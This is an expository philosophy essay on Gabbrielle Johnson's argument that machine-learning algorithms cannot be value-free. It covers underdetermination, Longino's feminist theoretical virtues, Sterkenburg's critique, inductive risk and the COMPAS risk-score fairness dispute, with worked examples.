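# Gabbrielle Johnson's "Are Algorithms Value-Free?" and feminist theoretical virtues in machine learning

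## The question Johnson asks, and why data alone cannot settle a prediction

*Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), a paper by the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, is about machine learning, in which a program uses past examples to make predictions about new cases. Johnson argues that no such program could be free of social and ethical values if people use it to make decisions about other people, and that better engineering would not change this. Her arguments come from feminist philosophy of science, where philosophers had long debated whether a scientist's social values should influence the step from evidence to conclusion.

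Johnson works on bias in minds and machines. Her curriculum vitae lists a 2019 doctorate from UCLA and a post as associate professor at Claremont McKenna College in California (Johnson 2026). She was already giving talks on the paper's material in 2019, and an earlier title was "Canons of Algorithmic Inference".

### Three readings of the question

*Are Algorithms Value-Free?* starts from a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of respondents thought programs could make decisions free of human bias, while 58% thought programs would always reflect it. It is not obvious what the respondents had in mind, and Johnson distinguishes three possibilities.

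Johnson thinks it is plainly false that programs are free of human values. Their code may be mathematics and their data may be facts, but data about people record how a society has treated them. An arrest record depends on where the police were patrolling as well as on who broke the law.

A more careful person grants that the data are tainted and asks about the design. Engineers may make neutral choices and do the best they can with what they have, or they may not, because their employer wants profit. Either way, the answer only describes how engineers behave. Even if it were discouraging, we could still hope that better engineers, under less pressure, would be able to make neutral choices.

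Johnson asks whether that hope makes sense by considering whether even a superhuman engineer with no self-interest could build a value-free algorithm. If not, values are part of how the algorithm works, and no reform of the industry will remove them. She pursues only this question, and she ignores bugs and the way companies split the work among many teams. She wants to give the defender of neutrality the best possible case, because a failure there would show that neutrality fails in every case.

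Johnson asks whether anyone, even an ideal engineer, could do a real job neutrally. Her claim covers programs that replace or supplement human judgement, run on real-world data and affect other people. She sets aside imaginary algorithms that run on invented data and affect nobody. This restriction is fair, since nobody is worried about those algorithms, but it gives "in principle" a narrower sense than it first seems to have.

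Every program built for a purpose has values among its causes, because someone's values led them to work on the problem. That would be enough for Johnson to answer that algorithms are not value-free, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Values in Machine Learning*, a critical study of her argument, sets this sense of "value-laden" aside as trivial. The question worth arguing about is whether values have to serve as reasons for the engineer's design choices.

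### Why the facts are not enough

*Dragnet objectivity* is the idea that an investigator could reach conclusions from facts alone, with no speculation or personal interest. Johnson borrows the term from the philosopher Louise Antony, who named it after *Dragnet*, an American police series of the 1950s and 1960s. Its Sergeant Joe Friday, whose catchphrase was "just the facts", is the popular picture of an objective investigator. A computer looks like a good candidate for this kind of objectivity because a program has no stake in the result.

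Nobody can meet this standard, and the obstacle is *induction* rather than human weakness. Johnson uses the term for any inference whose conclusion goes beyond what its premises contain, such as predicting the next case from earlier ones or settling on the best explanation of some clues. An investigator who kept strictly to the facts could only record them. Even Friday went beyond the clues when he named a suspect.

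Any finite body of evidence fits more than one conclusion, a fact that philosophers call *underdetermination*. Johnson constructs a rival to any theory that fits the evidence by proposing a second theory, on which the evidence merely makes the first look true. Such rivals tend to be exotic (an evil demon arranged the clues), but underdetermination is an ordinary problem in machine learning, as the example further down shows.

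Induction differs from deduction in two ways, and Johnson later builds a separate argument on each. The simpler difference is that an inductive conclusion can be false even when all its premises are true. If the evidence makes a conclusion 99% certain, there is still a 1% chance that it is wrong. Johnson's argument from the consequences of error starts from this possibility.

The other difference concerns justification, which troubled David Hume in the eighteenth century. Unlike a valid deduction, which is good however the world turns out, an induction is good only if, roughly, unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Past success can't justify assuming that they do, because arguing that nature will stay uniform since it has been uniform so far already relies on induction. Hume's problem therefore puts in doubt whether past cases support a prediction to any degree, which is much worse than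 a leftover 1% of doubt. Johnson draws on induction's dependence on what the world is like when she argues that no clean line divides scientific values from social ones.

Hume himself replied that people assume the uniformity of nature by instinct. Johnson objects that this principle is close to empty. A new loan applicant resembles some earlier borrowers in income and others in age, and "the future will be like the past" gives no way to choose between the resemblances. Where the principle does have content, it can do harm, because a program built on the assumption that the future will repeat an unjust past will predict more of the same. *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* (2026) extends that worry, arguing that the uniformity assumption erodes human agency.

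John Norton rejects Hume's framing. He holds that each induction is justified by particular facts about its subject rather than by a universal principle, and Johnson concedes that his case is compelling. But even on his view, justifying an induction takes something beyond the data, and Johnson's next step requires only that.

### The same gap in machine learning

Suppose a lender describes each applicant by three yes-or-no features: has a job, owns a home, has borrowed before. That makes eight possible profiles, and the lender has records for six of them. Assume for simplicity that people with the same profile always behave alike, so the records settle whether applicants with those six profiles will repay. Applicants with each of the other two profiles could either repay or not, so the records are consistent with four possible outcomes. The table shows how many of the two new cases each prediction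 gets right.

| Prediction for the two new cases | World: yes, yes | World: yes, no | World: no, yes | World: no, no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every row averages one correct prediction out of two, the same as flipping a coin. Studying the old records more cleverly would not help the lender, because those records are the same in all four worlds.

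The averages are equal only because every world in the table has equal weight. Suppose the lender gives a weight of 70% to the world where both applicants repay, and 10% to each of the others. Predicting "yes" twice now gets 1.6 cases right on average, and predicting "no" twice gets 0.4. One prediction is better than another given those weights, but the lender did not get the weights from the six records.

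David Wolpert proved a general version of this in the 1990s, the *no-free-lunch theorem*. If every possible way of labelling the unseen cases counts equally, then all learning methods, sensible or perverse, do equally well on those cases on average. Sterkenburg objects that equal weighting amounts to assuming a world so random that nobody could learn anything in it, and that we have no reason to assume this. A weaker result holds without the assumption, namely that every learning method does badly in some possible situations. Johnson mentions the theorem only in a note, and the weaker result is enough for her because it means that data alone cannot make a method good in every situation.

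A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that takes training data and returns a *trained model*, which then makes predictions about new cases. Sterkenburg's example is a system for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989. Their training data were images of digits from zip codes on real mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York, each with its correct label. The learning algorithm adjusted the connection weights in a neural network to reduce its errors on those images. The trained model was the network with its final weights, which could then label new digits. The group measured errors with a *loss function*, a rule that sets how heavily each kind of prediction error counts. They used the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones, since their training method could not work with a simple count of mistakes.

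The *inductive bias* of a learning algorithm is the set of assumptions that make it favour some generalisations over others. The layout of the digit reader's network built in many of these assumptions by limiting in advance the patterns it could learn. The term does not imply unfairness. An algorithm without any inductive bias would have no basis for choosing between generalisations, just as the lender had no basis for choosing between the four worlds.

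Johnson mostly writes just "algorithm", and Sterkenburg complains that this leaves it unclear which stage she means. Her definition, which covers programs that learn from patterns in data to build a predictive model, fits the learning algorithm. Her main example, a tool that scores criminal defendants, fits the trained model. The ambiguity matters for her argument because values could enter an engineer's choice of inductive bias without entering an official's decision that a trained model is accurate enough to use, or the reverse.

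### Canons of inference and the value-free ideal

People make successful inductions all the time, so they must rely on non-evidential assumptions to narrow the conclusions the evidence leaves open. Johnson calls these assumptions *canons of inference*, a phrase she takes from Isaac Levi by way of the philosopher Heather Douglas. In everyday thinking they include rules of thumb, and in machine learning they include parameters, filters and constraints. Antony calls the same things biases. Johnson is willing to use that word neutrally but does not use it here, to avoid arguments about its connotations.

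The category is broad. It includes factual guesses about a subject, such as that a digit shifted slightly to the left is still the same digit, and general preferences, such as a liking for simple theories. Norton has cautioned against calling such things "values" or "virtues", because the words suggest that they are ends in themselves and that scientists may choose among them freely. Sterkenburg similarly sees no obvious reason to treat an assumption about a particular domain as a value. His doubt seems right for the shifted digit but less clearly right for simplicity. It bears on Johnson's next step, where she goes from speaking of canons to speaking of values.

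In 1962 the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn addressed the question of which canons scientists should adopt. He argued that each research tradition brings its own package of assumptions, called a paradigm, along with the only standards for judging those assumptions. Critics called this relativism, and Imre Lakatos said that it made the choice between theories "a matter of mob psychology". In 1977 Kuhn offered five virtues as common ground. A good theory is accurate, consistent (with itself and with other accepted theories), broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new findings. Philosophers came to call these virtues *epistemic values* because they thought they led towards truth.

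Kuhn did not expect the list to settle every dispute. One theory may be simpler and its rival more accurate, and the list doesn't rank simplicity against accuracy. Johnson applies the point to computing with the slogan that "there can be no algorithm for building algorithms". She admits that the slogan uses "algorithm" in two senses. People can write programs that build other programs, but she thinks nobody can write a procedure that picks the right way to learn for every problem.

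The *value-free ideal* grew out of Kuhn's list. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, takes the standard formulation from Douglas's 2009 book: scientists should keep their evaluation and acceptance of results "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". This is a norm, so showing that scientists often break it does not refute it. The name is misleading because the ideal permits epistemic values. Douglas later proposed a more exact but clumsier name, the "epistemic-values-only-in-scientific-inference ideal".

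The word "inference" in that label matters as much as "epistemic". Everyone in the debate accepts that social values may guide a scientist's choice of research topic, and that ambition or a wish to cure a disease may drive the work. To these accepted roles for values, Elliott adds setting ethical rules for studies and using results in public policy. Johnson likewise accepts that values may shape which machine learning problems a company tackles and what it hopes to earn. She leaves all these roles out of her argument, but they are not fully separate from inference. Elliott cites Kathleen Okruhlik, who pointed out that how good a theory seems depends on its rivals, and that scientists' values affect which rivals they propose.

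The data do not settle which type of regression or loss function an engineer should use. Under the ideal, roughly, the engineer would choose the option that does best on Kuhn's five virtues, without considering who gains or loses by it. If an engineer could make every such choice this way, the algorithm would count as value-free despite its assumptions. This is the most charitable version of what 40% of the Pew respondents believed. Johnson attacks this version by arguing that nobody can separate the permitted values from the forbidden ones, and that the risk of error brings ethics into inference anyway.

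She needs those further arguments because underdetermination alone does not defeat the value-free ideal. Elliott, following Kristen Intemann, notes that a gap between evidence and conclusion shows at most that social values do influence science, not whether they should. A defender of the ideal can tell scientists to suspend judgement until the evidence and epistemic values are enough to decide. Justin Biddle replies that scientists face such gaps too often for this advice to be practical. The advice seems even harder to apply to a program designed to return an answer for each new case.

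Elliott reports in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that most philosophers working on the subject no longer think the ideal is tenable. He is a critic of it himself, but it still has defenders. *The Routledge Handbook of Values and Science*, edited by Elliott and Richards (2026), contains both his chapter and one by Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga, who have argued that value freedom is worth pursuing. Philip Kitcher has proposed a milder rule, that epistemic values should outrank all others. Matthew Brown replies that the ideal is all or nothing, and that people who defend weaker versions are really discussing how to manage values in science. Elliott thinks Brown may be wrong in principle, since philosophers can reasonably formulate the ideal in several ways. But he agrees with Brown in practice, and would rather philosophers work out how scientists can handle the influence of values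 responsibly than keep debating the ideal.

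## Whether epistemic virtues can be separated from social values

The value-free ideal makes sense only if we can tell the values it permits from those it forbids. Johnson argues that the two can't be cleanly separated. She calls this the argument against demarcation, which she takes from the philosopher of science Helen Longino.

### Longino's two lists

In *Gender, politics, and the theoretical virtues*, Longino (1995) compared the traditional virtues with a second list she had collected from feminist writing about science. She expanded the argument a year later in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*. Both lists include empirical adequacy, her term for agreement with observation, but their other virtues often conflict. She takes two opposed virtues and asks what reason a scientist could have for preferring one. If the only reasons available in some setting are political, the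 traditional virtue is not purely a guide to truth there.

Longino calls a virtue feminist if it helps inquiry to reveal gender, and especially unequal power that existing theories hide. She doesn't claim that women naturally favour the second list, and she knows of no evidence that they do. She also doesn't tell feminists to adopt these virtues, which she needs for this argument mainly as a comparison.

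Longino works through three such contrasts, and Johnson takes up two of them. One is between consistency with accepted theories and novelty, which means differing from those theories in significant ways. Longino grants that consistency is a good guide to truth if the accepted theories are true. But if those theories have obscured gender, a new theory that fits them will tend to obscure it too. Her example is the primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who paid more attention to female primates but kept the framework of sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by its evolutionary advantages. Critics such as Donna Haraway objected that this framework retained old assumptions about self-interested individuals. Longino thinks one reason other scientists took such work seriously was that it didn't change the basic theory.

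This looks like the weaker of Johnson's two contrasts. A scientist may want consistency with accepted theories because she believes they are mostly right. That is a reason about truth, even if the effect is conservative.

Johnson's other contrast is between simplicity and *ontological heterogeneity*. A theory is heterogeneous if it gives equal standing to different kinds of things, rather than treating one kind as the standard and the others as variations on it. A simple theory, in Longino's sense, posits as few kinds as possible. Standard economics, for example, treats the head of a household as the economic actor and assumes that everyone else in the home has the same interests. A feminist rival treats the household as several people with different interests and unequal power.

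Suppose both theories fit the data equally well. Longino argues that an economist could legitimately reject the rival for being less simple only if simpler theories were more likely to be true, which assumes that the world itself is simple. An economist with no grounds for that assumption has no truth-related reason to choose the standard theory, and choosing it helps sustain an unequal family structure. Longino doesn't think preferring simplicity always has this effect, and it might not in a society that really valued diversity.

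### Johnson's two versions of the argument

Johnson finds two arguments in this material. The *justification version* is about the choice between lists:

1. Data alone do not settle an inductive conclusion, so anyone who draws one relies on some canons of inference.
2. Reasonable canons conflict, so people have to choose between them.
3. That choice needs a justification.
4. Defending the epistemic list by appeal to epistemic virtues assumes what is in question, and any further standard needs a justification of its own.
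5. So the justification either goes on forever or appeals at some point to social or political considerations.
6. If the reason for preferring epistemic virtues is itself social or political, no strict line separates the two kinds of value.

Johnson models premise 4 on Hume's point that we can't use induction to justify induction. The argument depends mostly on premise 5, and she admits in a note that her case for it is unfinished. Completing it would require showing that only non-epistemic values can end the regress. She suggests that justification has to stop somewhere because scientists have to get on with their work, and that where to stop is a practical decision.

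The *constitutive version* is about what the virtues are:

1. Whether an induction is justified depends on what the world is like.
2. In the same way, how simple a theory is, or how consistent with accepted theory, depends on a relation between the theory and the world.
3. Oppression has shaped the social world.
4. So anyone who follows simplicity or consistency in that world also follows some of its social values, knowingly or not.
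5. If adopting a virtue in some context depends in this way on the social features of the context, no strict line separates epistemic from social values there.

Johnson says this version may depart from what Longino intended, but she finds it the most compelling case against the value-free ideal. She compares it to the use of *proxies*. A lender who never asks about race may still use postcodes, which stand in for race where people of different races live in different areas. She thinks a property of an inference can also be a proxy, so an engineer who aims only for simplicity may unknowingly perpetuate a pattern of injustice.

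The comparison is a good warning to engineers, but it doesn't obviously support premise 5. A postcode is a proxy for race because the two are different but correlated. We can measure both and check how strong the correlation is. If simplicity is a proxy for injustice in the same sense, then we can tell simplicity and injustice apart, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

### Does the Ambien case fit?

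Johnson's main illustration of the constitutive version is the sleeping pill Ambien. By her account, US regulators approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials hadn't accounted for average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, researchers studying sleep aids and driving found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should. Many still had enough of the drug in them the next morning to make driving dangerous.

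Johnson blames an allegiance to simplicity. On her account, the researchers assumed a single kind of patient, and in a society that privileges men, that patient was male. She offers no evidence about the researchers' reasons, though, and they may have been following habit or saving money. Simplicity also can't explain why the standard patient was a man, since a single dose based on women's metabolism would have been just as simple. So it seems possible to object to the preference for men without objecting to simplicity.

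The larger difficulty is that the one-dose theory was inaccurate about how much of the drug women could safely take. Accuracy is on Kuhn's list and empirical adequacy is on Longino's, so the theory fails by either standard, without any appeal to social values. In the household example, by contrast, both theories fitted the data equally well, so the choice between them had to rest on simplicity.

Johnson could reply that the trials had not tested for the difference, so the data available at the time were consistent with both theories. Researchers then relied on simplicity to choose between them, and an unequal society affected how they applied it. This is a plausible account of how sexism can enter the work of researchers who mean no harm. But a defender of the value-free ideal can accept all of it and say that the researchers should have collected better evidence. The case shows that simplicity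 can be a bad guide when people differ in ways nobody has checked, but not that simplicity is partly a social value.

Johnson's other medical case, in a note, avoids the problem of inaccuracy. She reports that the vaccine Gardasil mainly targets two types of the virus HPV, and that African American women are about half as likely to have them. Neither Gardasil nor its successor works against the three types that most commonly affect these women. The vaccine can therefore work as its makers promise and still serve one group better than another. However, deciding which types to target looks like choosing a research topic, where the value-free ideal already allows social values.

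### Model types and loss functions

Johnson applies both versions to engineers' choices, such as the choice between parametric and non-parametric models. A parametric model has a fixed form with a set number of adjustable quantities, such as a straight line with a slope and a height. A non-parametric model can become more complicated as data accumulate. One common non-parametric method, *k-nearest neighbours*, can predict what a loan applicant will do from the past borrowers who most resemble that applicant.

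An engineer might choose the parametric model because it is simpler, or the non-parametric one because its flexibility suits a varied population. Johnson links that flexibility to ontological heterogeneity. On the justification version, the engineer must say why simplicity matters more than flexibility here. Johnson expects the answer to mention what the program is for and where people will use it, and these are social facts.

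Johnson may be right about cases like this invented one. A lender has records of 90 salaried borrowers and 10 self-employed ones. The rule "irregular income means default" is correct for 81 of the salaried borrowers but only 4 of the self-employed. Adding a separate rule for the self-employed gets 7 of those 10 right, but with so few records the improvement could easily be luck, so the data don't settle which model to use. Simplicity favours the single rule, and if the difference between the groups is real, the resulting errors fall on the self-employed. This case is closer to the household example than the Ambien case is. Still, the engineer has a reason concerned with truth to prefer the single rule, because flexible models tend to fit chance patterns in small samples.

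Johnson uses the loss function to illustrate the constitutive version. Ideally, a loss function matches the actual harm a wrong prediction would do. But that harm has many dimensions. When a lender turns down someone who would have repaid, the lender loses some interest and the applicant may lose a house. A function that accurately measures the lender's losses differs from one that accurately measures everyone's, and the engineer can't determine from the repayment records which to use.

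Anyone pursuing accuracy must first specify what counts as accurate. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) calls this step "value specification" and distinguishes it from choosing between values. One of its examples is the F-beta measure, a score for classifiers in which beta sets how much missed cases count relative to false alarms. Two engineers who both care only about accuracy could set beta differently and prefer different models.

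The loss function seems to me Johnson's strongest example from machine learning. But its force comes from the question of whose losses count, and one can ask that question without accepting that simplicity or consistency has a social hierarchy built into it.

### Sterkenburg's reply

Sterkenburg thinks the demarcation argument is too hasty. He first considers what it means to call a choice value-laden, using a classification by the philosopher Zina Ward. Values can cause a choice, or the choice can affect things people value. Values can also be reasons, either the *motivating* reasons for which someone actually acts or the *justifying* reasons that count in favour of the act. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing home votes for more generous health benefits for the elderly. His motivating reason is profit, but he can cite inequality in health care as a justifying reason.

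Sterkenburg sets the causal senses aside as trivial and asks about engineers' reasons. This is a problem for the Ambien case, because harm to women is an effect of the dosing decision, and a sexist society may be among its causes, but neither fact makes a social value anyone's reason for preferring a simple theory. Johnson could answer that the constitutive version concerns the nature of the virtues, not anyone's reasons. She would then need to explain how a virtue can contain a social value that is neither a cause nor a reason, and the proxy comparison doesn't explain this.

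Against the justification version, Sterkenburg argues that even if the regress exhausts our epistemic reasons, it does not by itself bring in social ones. If Hume is right that no inductive assumption has an ultimate justification, then social values can't supply one either, or they would solve the problem of induction. Johnson suggests that someone must decide where justification stops, but Sterkenburg says this presupposes a view of justification on which designers really do have to make that decision. I think his reply succeeds against premise 5 as Johnson states it. She could retreat to the claim that engineers in fact choose for social reasons when the other reasons run out, but that would be a claim about how engineers behave, and she wanted one about what is possible even for an ideal engineer.

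Sterkenburg next argues that people can fill the gap between data and conclusion with assumptions they believe to be true. Suppose a chemist finds that a sample of some salt has a particular crystal form. She believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form, so she predicts that other samples of the salt will have it too. The data don't support this prediction without her belief about crystals. In Bayesian learning, where a learner starts with probabilities and updates them on evidence, she would build that belief into her starting probabilities. Sterkenburg suspects that the belief is not a value. If he is right, the demarcation argument does not apply to it.

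Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, reaches a conclusion like Johnson's from the no-free-lunch theorem. She argues that if all learning methods are equally accurate on average, accuracy can't favour one theory over another. Other epistemic virtues can't either, because they matter only if they lead to accuracy, so non-epistemic values are the natural replacement. The theorem gives every possible labelling equal weight, and critics object that these weights depend on how we describe the problem. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we ask whether the next cube's side will be 1 cm or less. Equal weights on "yes" and "no" give a probability of one half. If we instead divide the possible face areas, which go up to 4 square cm, into four equal bands, the same cubes fall in the lowest band, and equal weights give one quarter. Johnson's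 argument doesn't need equal weights, because ordinary underdetermination is enough for her first premise. Sterkenburg thinks Dotan doesn't need them either, but he answers both her and Johnson that assumptions about the subject can fill the gap.

He also offers a reason to value simplicity that depends on accuracy. *Empirical risk minimisation* is the rule of taking a set of candidate models and choosing the one with the fewest errors on the training data. If the set is limited enough, and the training cases are a large random sample of the cases the model will face, then the chosen model will very probably be almost as accurate as the best one in the set. For a finite set of N models and n training cases, a standard bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate exceeds the best model's by no more than

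2 √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 training cases and δ at 5%, the bound is about 4.6 percentage points for a thousand candidate models and 5.9 for a million. A smaller set gives a tighter guarantee. An engineer can therefore prefer a restricted set of models because it makes accuracy easier to secure, without treating simplicity as a virtue in its own right.

The guarantee has limits that matter for Johnson's cases. It compares the chosen model only with others in the set, which may all be bad. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Sterkenburg notes that this is often implausible and that theorists assume it partly to simplify the mathematics. The guarantee covers only the average error, so a model can satisfy it and still do badly on ten self-employed borrowers. And the classical theory doesn't explain why modern deep learning often works well with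 extremely complex sets of models.

The 1989 digit reader shows how such reasons combine in practice. LeCun's group limited the number of adjustable weights to make the network more likely to generalise correctly. To do this, they drew on their knowledge of images, for instance that a detector for some feature is likely to be useful in more than one part of a picture. Those reasons concerned accuracy, but the group also had to choose the exact shape of the network's response functions and the random weights it started from. Sterkenburg thinks that accuracy didn't determine a unique answer to such questions and that convenience helped to settle them. Relying on convenience breaks a strict rule that only epistemic values may guide inference, but convenience is very different from sexism, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether it counts as the sort of value Johnson has in mind.

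Sterkenburg accepts that non-epistemic judgements are unavoidable in designing a learning algorithm, and denies only that epistemic reasons reduce to them. He also concedes that his focus on the learning algorithm is narrow. He had treated the loss function as part of stating the problem, before the learning starts, but he admits that real projects don't keep the two stages apart, so social and ethical considerations plausibly affect the design of the algorithm as well. His 2024 draft was less accommodating, and its abstract said that a general argument from underdetermination "does not warrant" the conclusion that algorithms are value-laden. In the December 2025 revision, he calls some of the arguments "too quick" but supports the same conclusion by looking at how people build these systems. He barely addresses the argument from inductive risk, although he notes that philosophers generally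 consider it the strongest argument of this kind.

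## The cost of being wrong, and the case of criminal risk scores

Johnson's second argument relies on the plainer point that an inductive conclusion can be false however good the evidence for it. *Inductive risk* is the chance of such an error, together with the harm that would follow. This argument does not require her to show that simplicity or consistency is partly a social value.

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its classic form in 1953, in a paper called "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments":

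1. No inductive conclusion is certain.
2. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is at least partly an ethical question.
5. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
6. So a scientist's job includes making ethical judgements.

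Johnson adapts one of Rudner's examples, in which one team of engineers makes seat belt buckles and another makes trouser buckles. Either team may be wrong to think its buckles are sound, but the seat belt team should want much better evidence before saying that they are.

Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and added that scientists speak with authority, so other people act on their mistakes. She asks scientists to be neither reckless nor negligent. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) note in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that this standard makes scientists responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee. Johnson thinks the point applies even more strongly to machine learning, because one program can affect far more people than one scientist's judgement can.

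### Setting the threshold

Johnson's own example is a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. An accuracy of 75% is annoying but tolerable if an office uses the program to switch on the lights, but the engineer should demand near perfection if a self-driving car uses it to avoid hitting pedestrians. She concludes that an engineer can't simply aim for accuracy, because how much accuracy is enough depends on the consequences of errors.

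Elementary decision theory makes this more exact. Let p be the probability that the shape ahead of the car is a person. Braking for nothing is a false positive, with cost C_FP, and failing to brake for a person is a false negative, with cost C_FN. The expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of driving on is p × C_FN. Braking is the better choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

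If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If hitting someone is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, it is 0.001. Suppose the program gives some shape a 2% chance of being a person. The car should brake, but the office lights should stay off, because there the two errors are about equally bad. The evidence and the probability are the same in both cases, and the only difference is how bad each error is.

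The formula also shows that "demand more confidence when the stakes are high" is ambiguous. The car needs 99.9% confidence to treat the road as clear but hardly any to treat a shape as a person. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If one image in a thousand contains a person, a detector that always answers "no" is 99.9% accurate but misses every person.

Johnson's accuracy figures concern a separate decision, whether a trained model is good enough to use. Sterkenburg considers that decision a natural place for the argument from inductive risk, but it comes after the learning step that interests him. Hicks and colleagues warn against taking such calculations too literally, because someone has to supply the probability and put outcomes as different as health and money on one scale.

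### What ProPublica found

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, is now called Equivant. Judges across the United States consult its scores when they decide on bail, sentencing or parole. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of risk scores from Broward County, Florida. Its reporters obtained the scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table gives the main results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which covered 7,214 defendants. The base rates in the second row are calculated from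 the published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

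ProPublica emphasised the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than black ones to have a low score. Equivant replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that comparing these error rates ignores the groups' different base rates of reoffending. Its defence relies on figures like those in the last row, which show that a medium or high score corresponds to about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

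According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its data that left too many reoffenders in it, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the figures in the last row but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the mistake does not explain the disparity that started the dispute.

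### Why both sides could be right

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) that ProPublica's measure and the company's measure constrain each other. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result the same year. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 100 people. In each group, it flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend.

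| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 | 12 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 20 | 8 |
| All non-reoffenders | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a member of group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag. In general, if b is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, then

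false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If v and t are the same for both groups but b is not, the false positive rates must differ. An engineer could bring group A's rate down to 10% by flagging only 5 of its 50 non-reoffenders. But to keep the share of flagged people who reoffend at 60%, the tool could then flag only 15% of group A's reoffenders. If it still flags 30 of them, 86% of the flagged people in group A reoffend, so a flag no longer indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

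Johnson writes that these three kinds of fairness can't all hold at once, but this is true only if the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. If the base rates are equal, the formula gives equal results, and a perfect tool makes no errors to distribute. COMPAS meets both conditions. The base rates were 51% and 39%, and its predictions of reoffending were right 61% of the time. But ProPublica measured reoffending by new arrests, so policing may account for some of the difference in base rates. Johnson notes that the conflict is mathematical and would also arise for judges working without a program.

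### Is the dispute about inductive risk?

Johnson thinks that people who want to balance false positives are repeating Rudner's argument. On her reading, they believe that wrongly labelling black defendants as dangerous does so much harm that courts should demand stronger evidence first, or stop making such assessments. Citing the philosopher Clinton Castro, she adds that American criminal justice already disproportionately disadvantages black people, so the same error may do a black defendant more harm. Supporters of the tools also argue from risk, because they expect judges to be more biased without scores. Johnson does not say who is right, and concludes only that both sides rely on ethical considerations when they argue about how the tool should work.

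That modest conclusion seems right, but inductive risk explains only part of the dispute. How bad each kind of error is determines the threshold, but isn't by itself a reason to equalise error rates. If a wrongful detention is equally bad whoever suffers it, everyone should face the same threshold, and the false positive rates will usually differ when the base rates do. Castro's point could justify a higher threshold for black defendants. For example, if a false positive were twice as bad as a miss for them, rather than equally bad, their threshold would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Even then, the error rates would be equal only by chance. Justifying equal rates requires a separate principle about equality between groups, such as the one behind James Johndrow and Kristian Lum's race-independent risk tool.

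Sterkenburg raises a different objection to Johnson's treatment of fairness criteria as canons of inference. He suggests that they instead define the learning problem, by specifying what would count as a good solution. Underdetermination arises only afterwards, when the engineer has to find one. Requiring equal false positive rates, for example, does not help the engineer predict whether a particular defendant will reoffend. This is a good reason not to call fairness criteria canons of inference, even if the two stages overlap in practice. It does not damage Rudner's argument, which requires only that somebody decides when a probability is high enough to act on.

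Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, reaches a conclusion close to Johnson's by examining the trade-offs that developers of such tools face. They have to frame the problem, choose data, weigh accuracy against explainability, adopt a conception of fairness, choose the form of the output, and decide how much to disclose. COMPAS illustrates several of these choices. Its general score is meant to predict any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, so a petty offence counts as much as a robbery. Northpointe also offers a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a judge who read men's and women's scores the same way would overestimate the women's risk.

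Even an ideal engineer would face these trade-offs, so Biddle's approach supports Johnson's conclusion without relying on her regress of justifications. But some of his examples, such as framing the problem, fall outside inference, and the value-free ideal already permits social values there. The choice of output is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because it determines whether the tool draws a conclusion at all.

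### Reporting probabilities instead

Defenders of the ideal can reject Rudner's fifth premise. In 1956 Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. If a program reports a 30% chance of reoffending, a judge who requires 60% before detaining someone can release the defendant. A caseworker who requires only 20% before offering someone a place in a job-training scheme can offer the same person one. Each can weigh the consequences of being wrong in their own decision, which neither could do if the program reported only "risky" or "safe".

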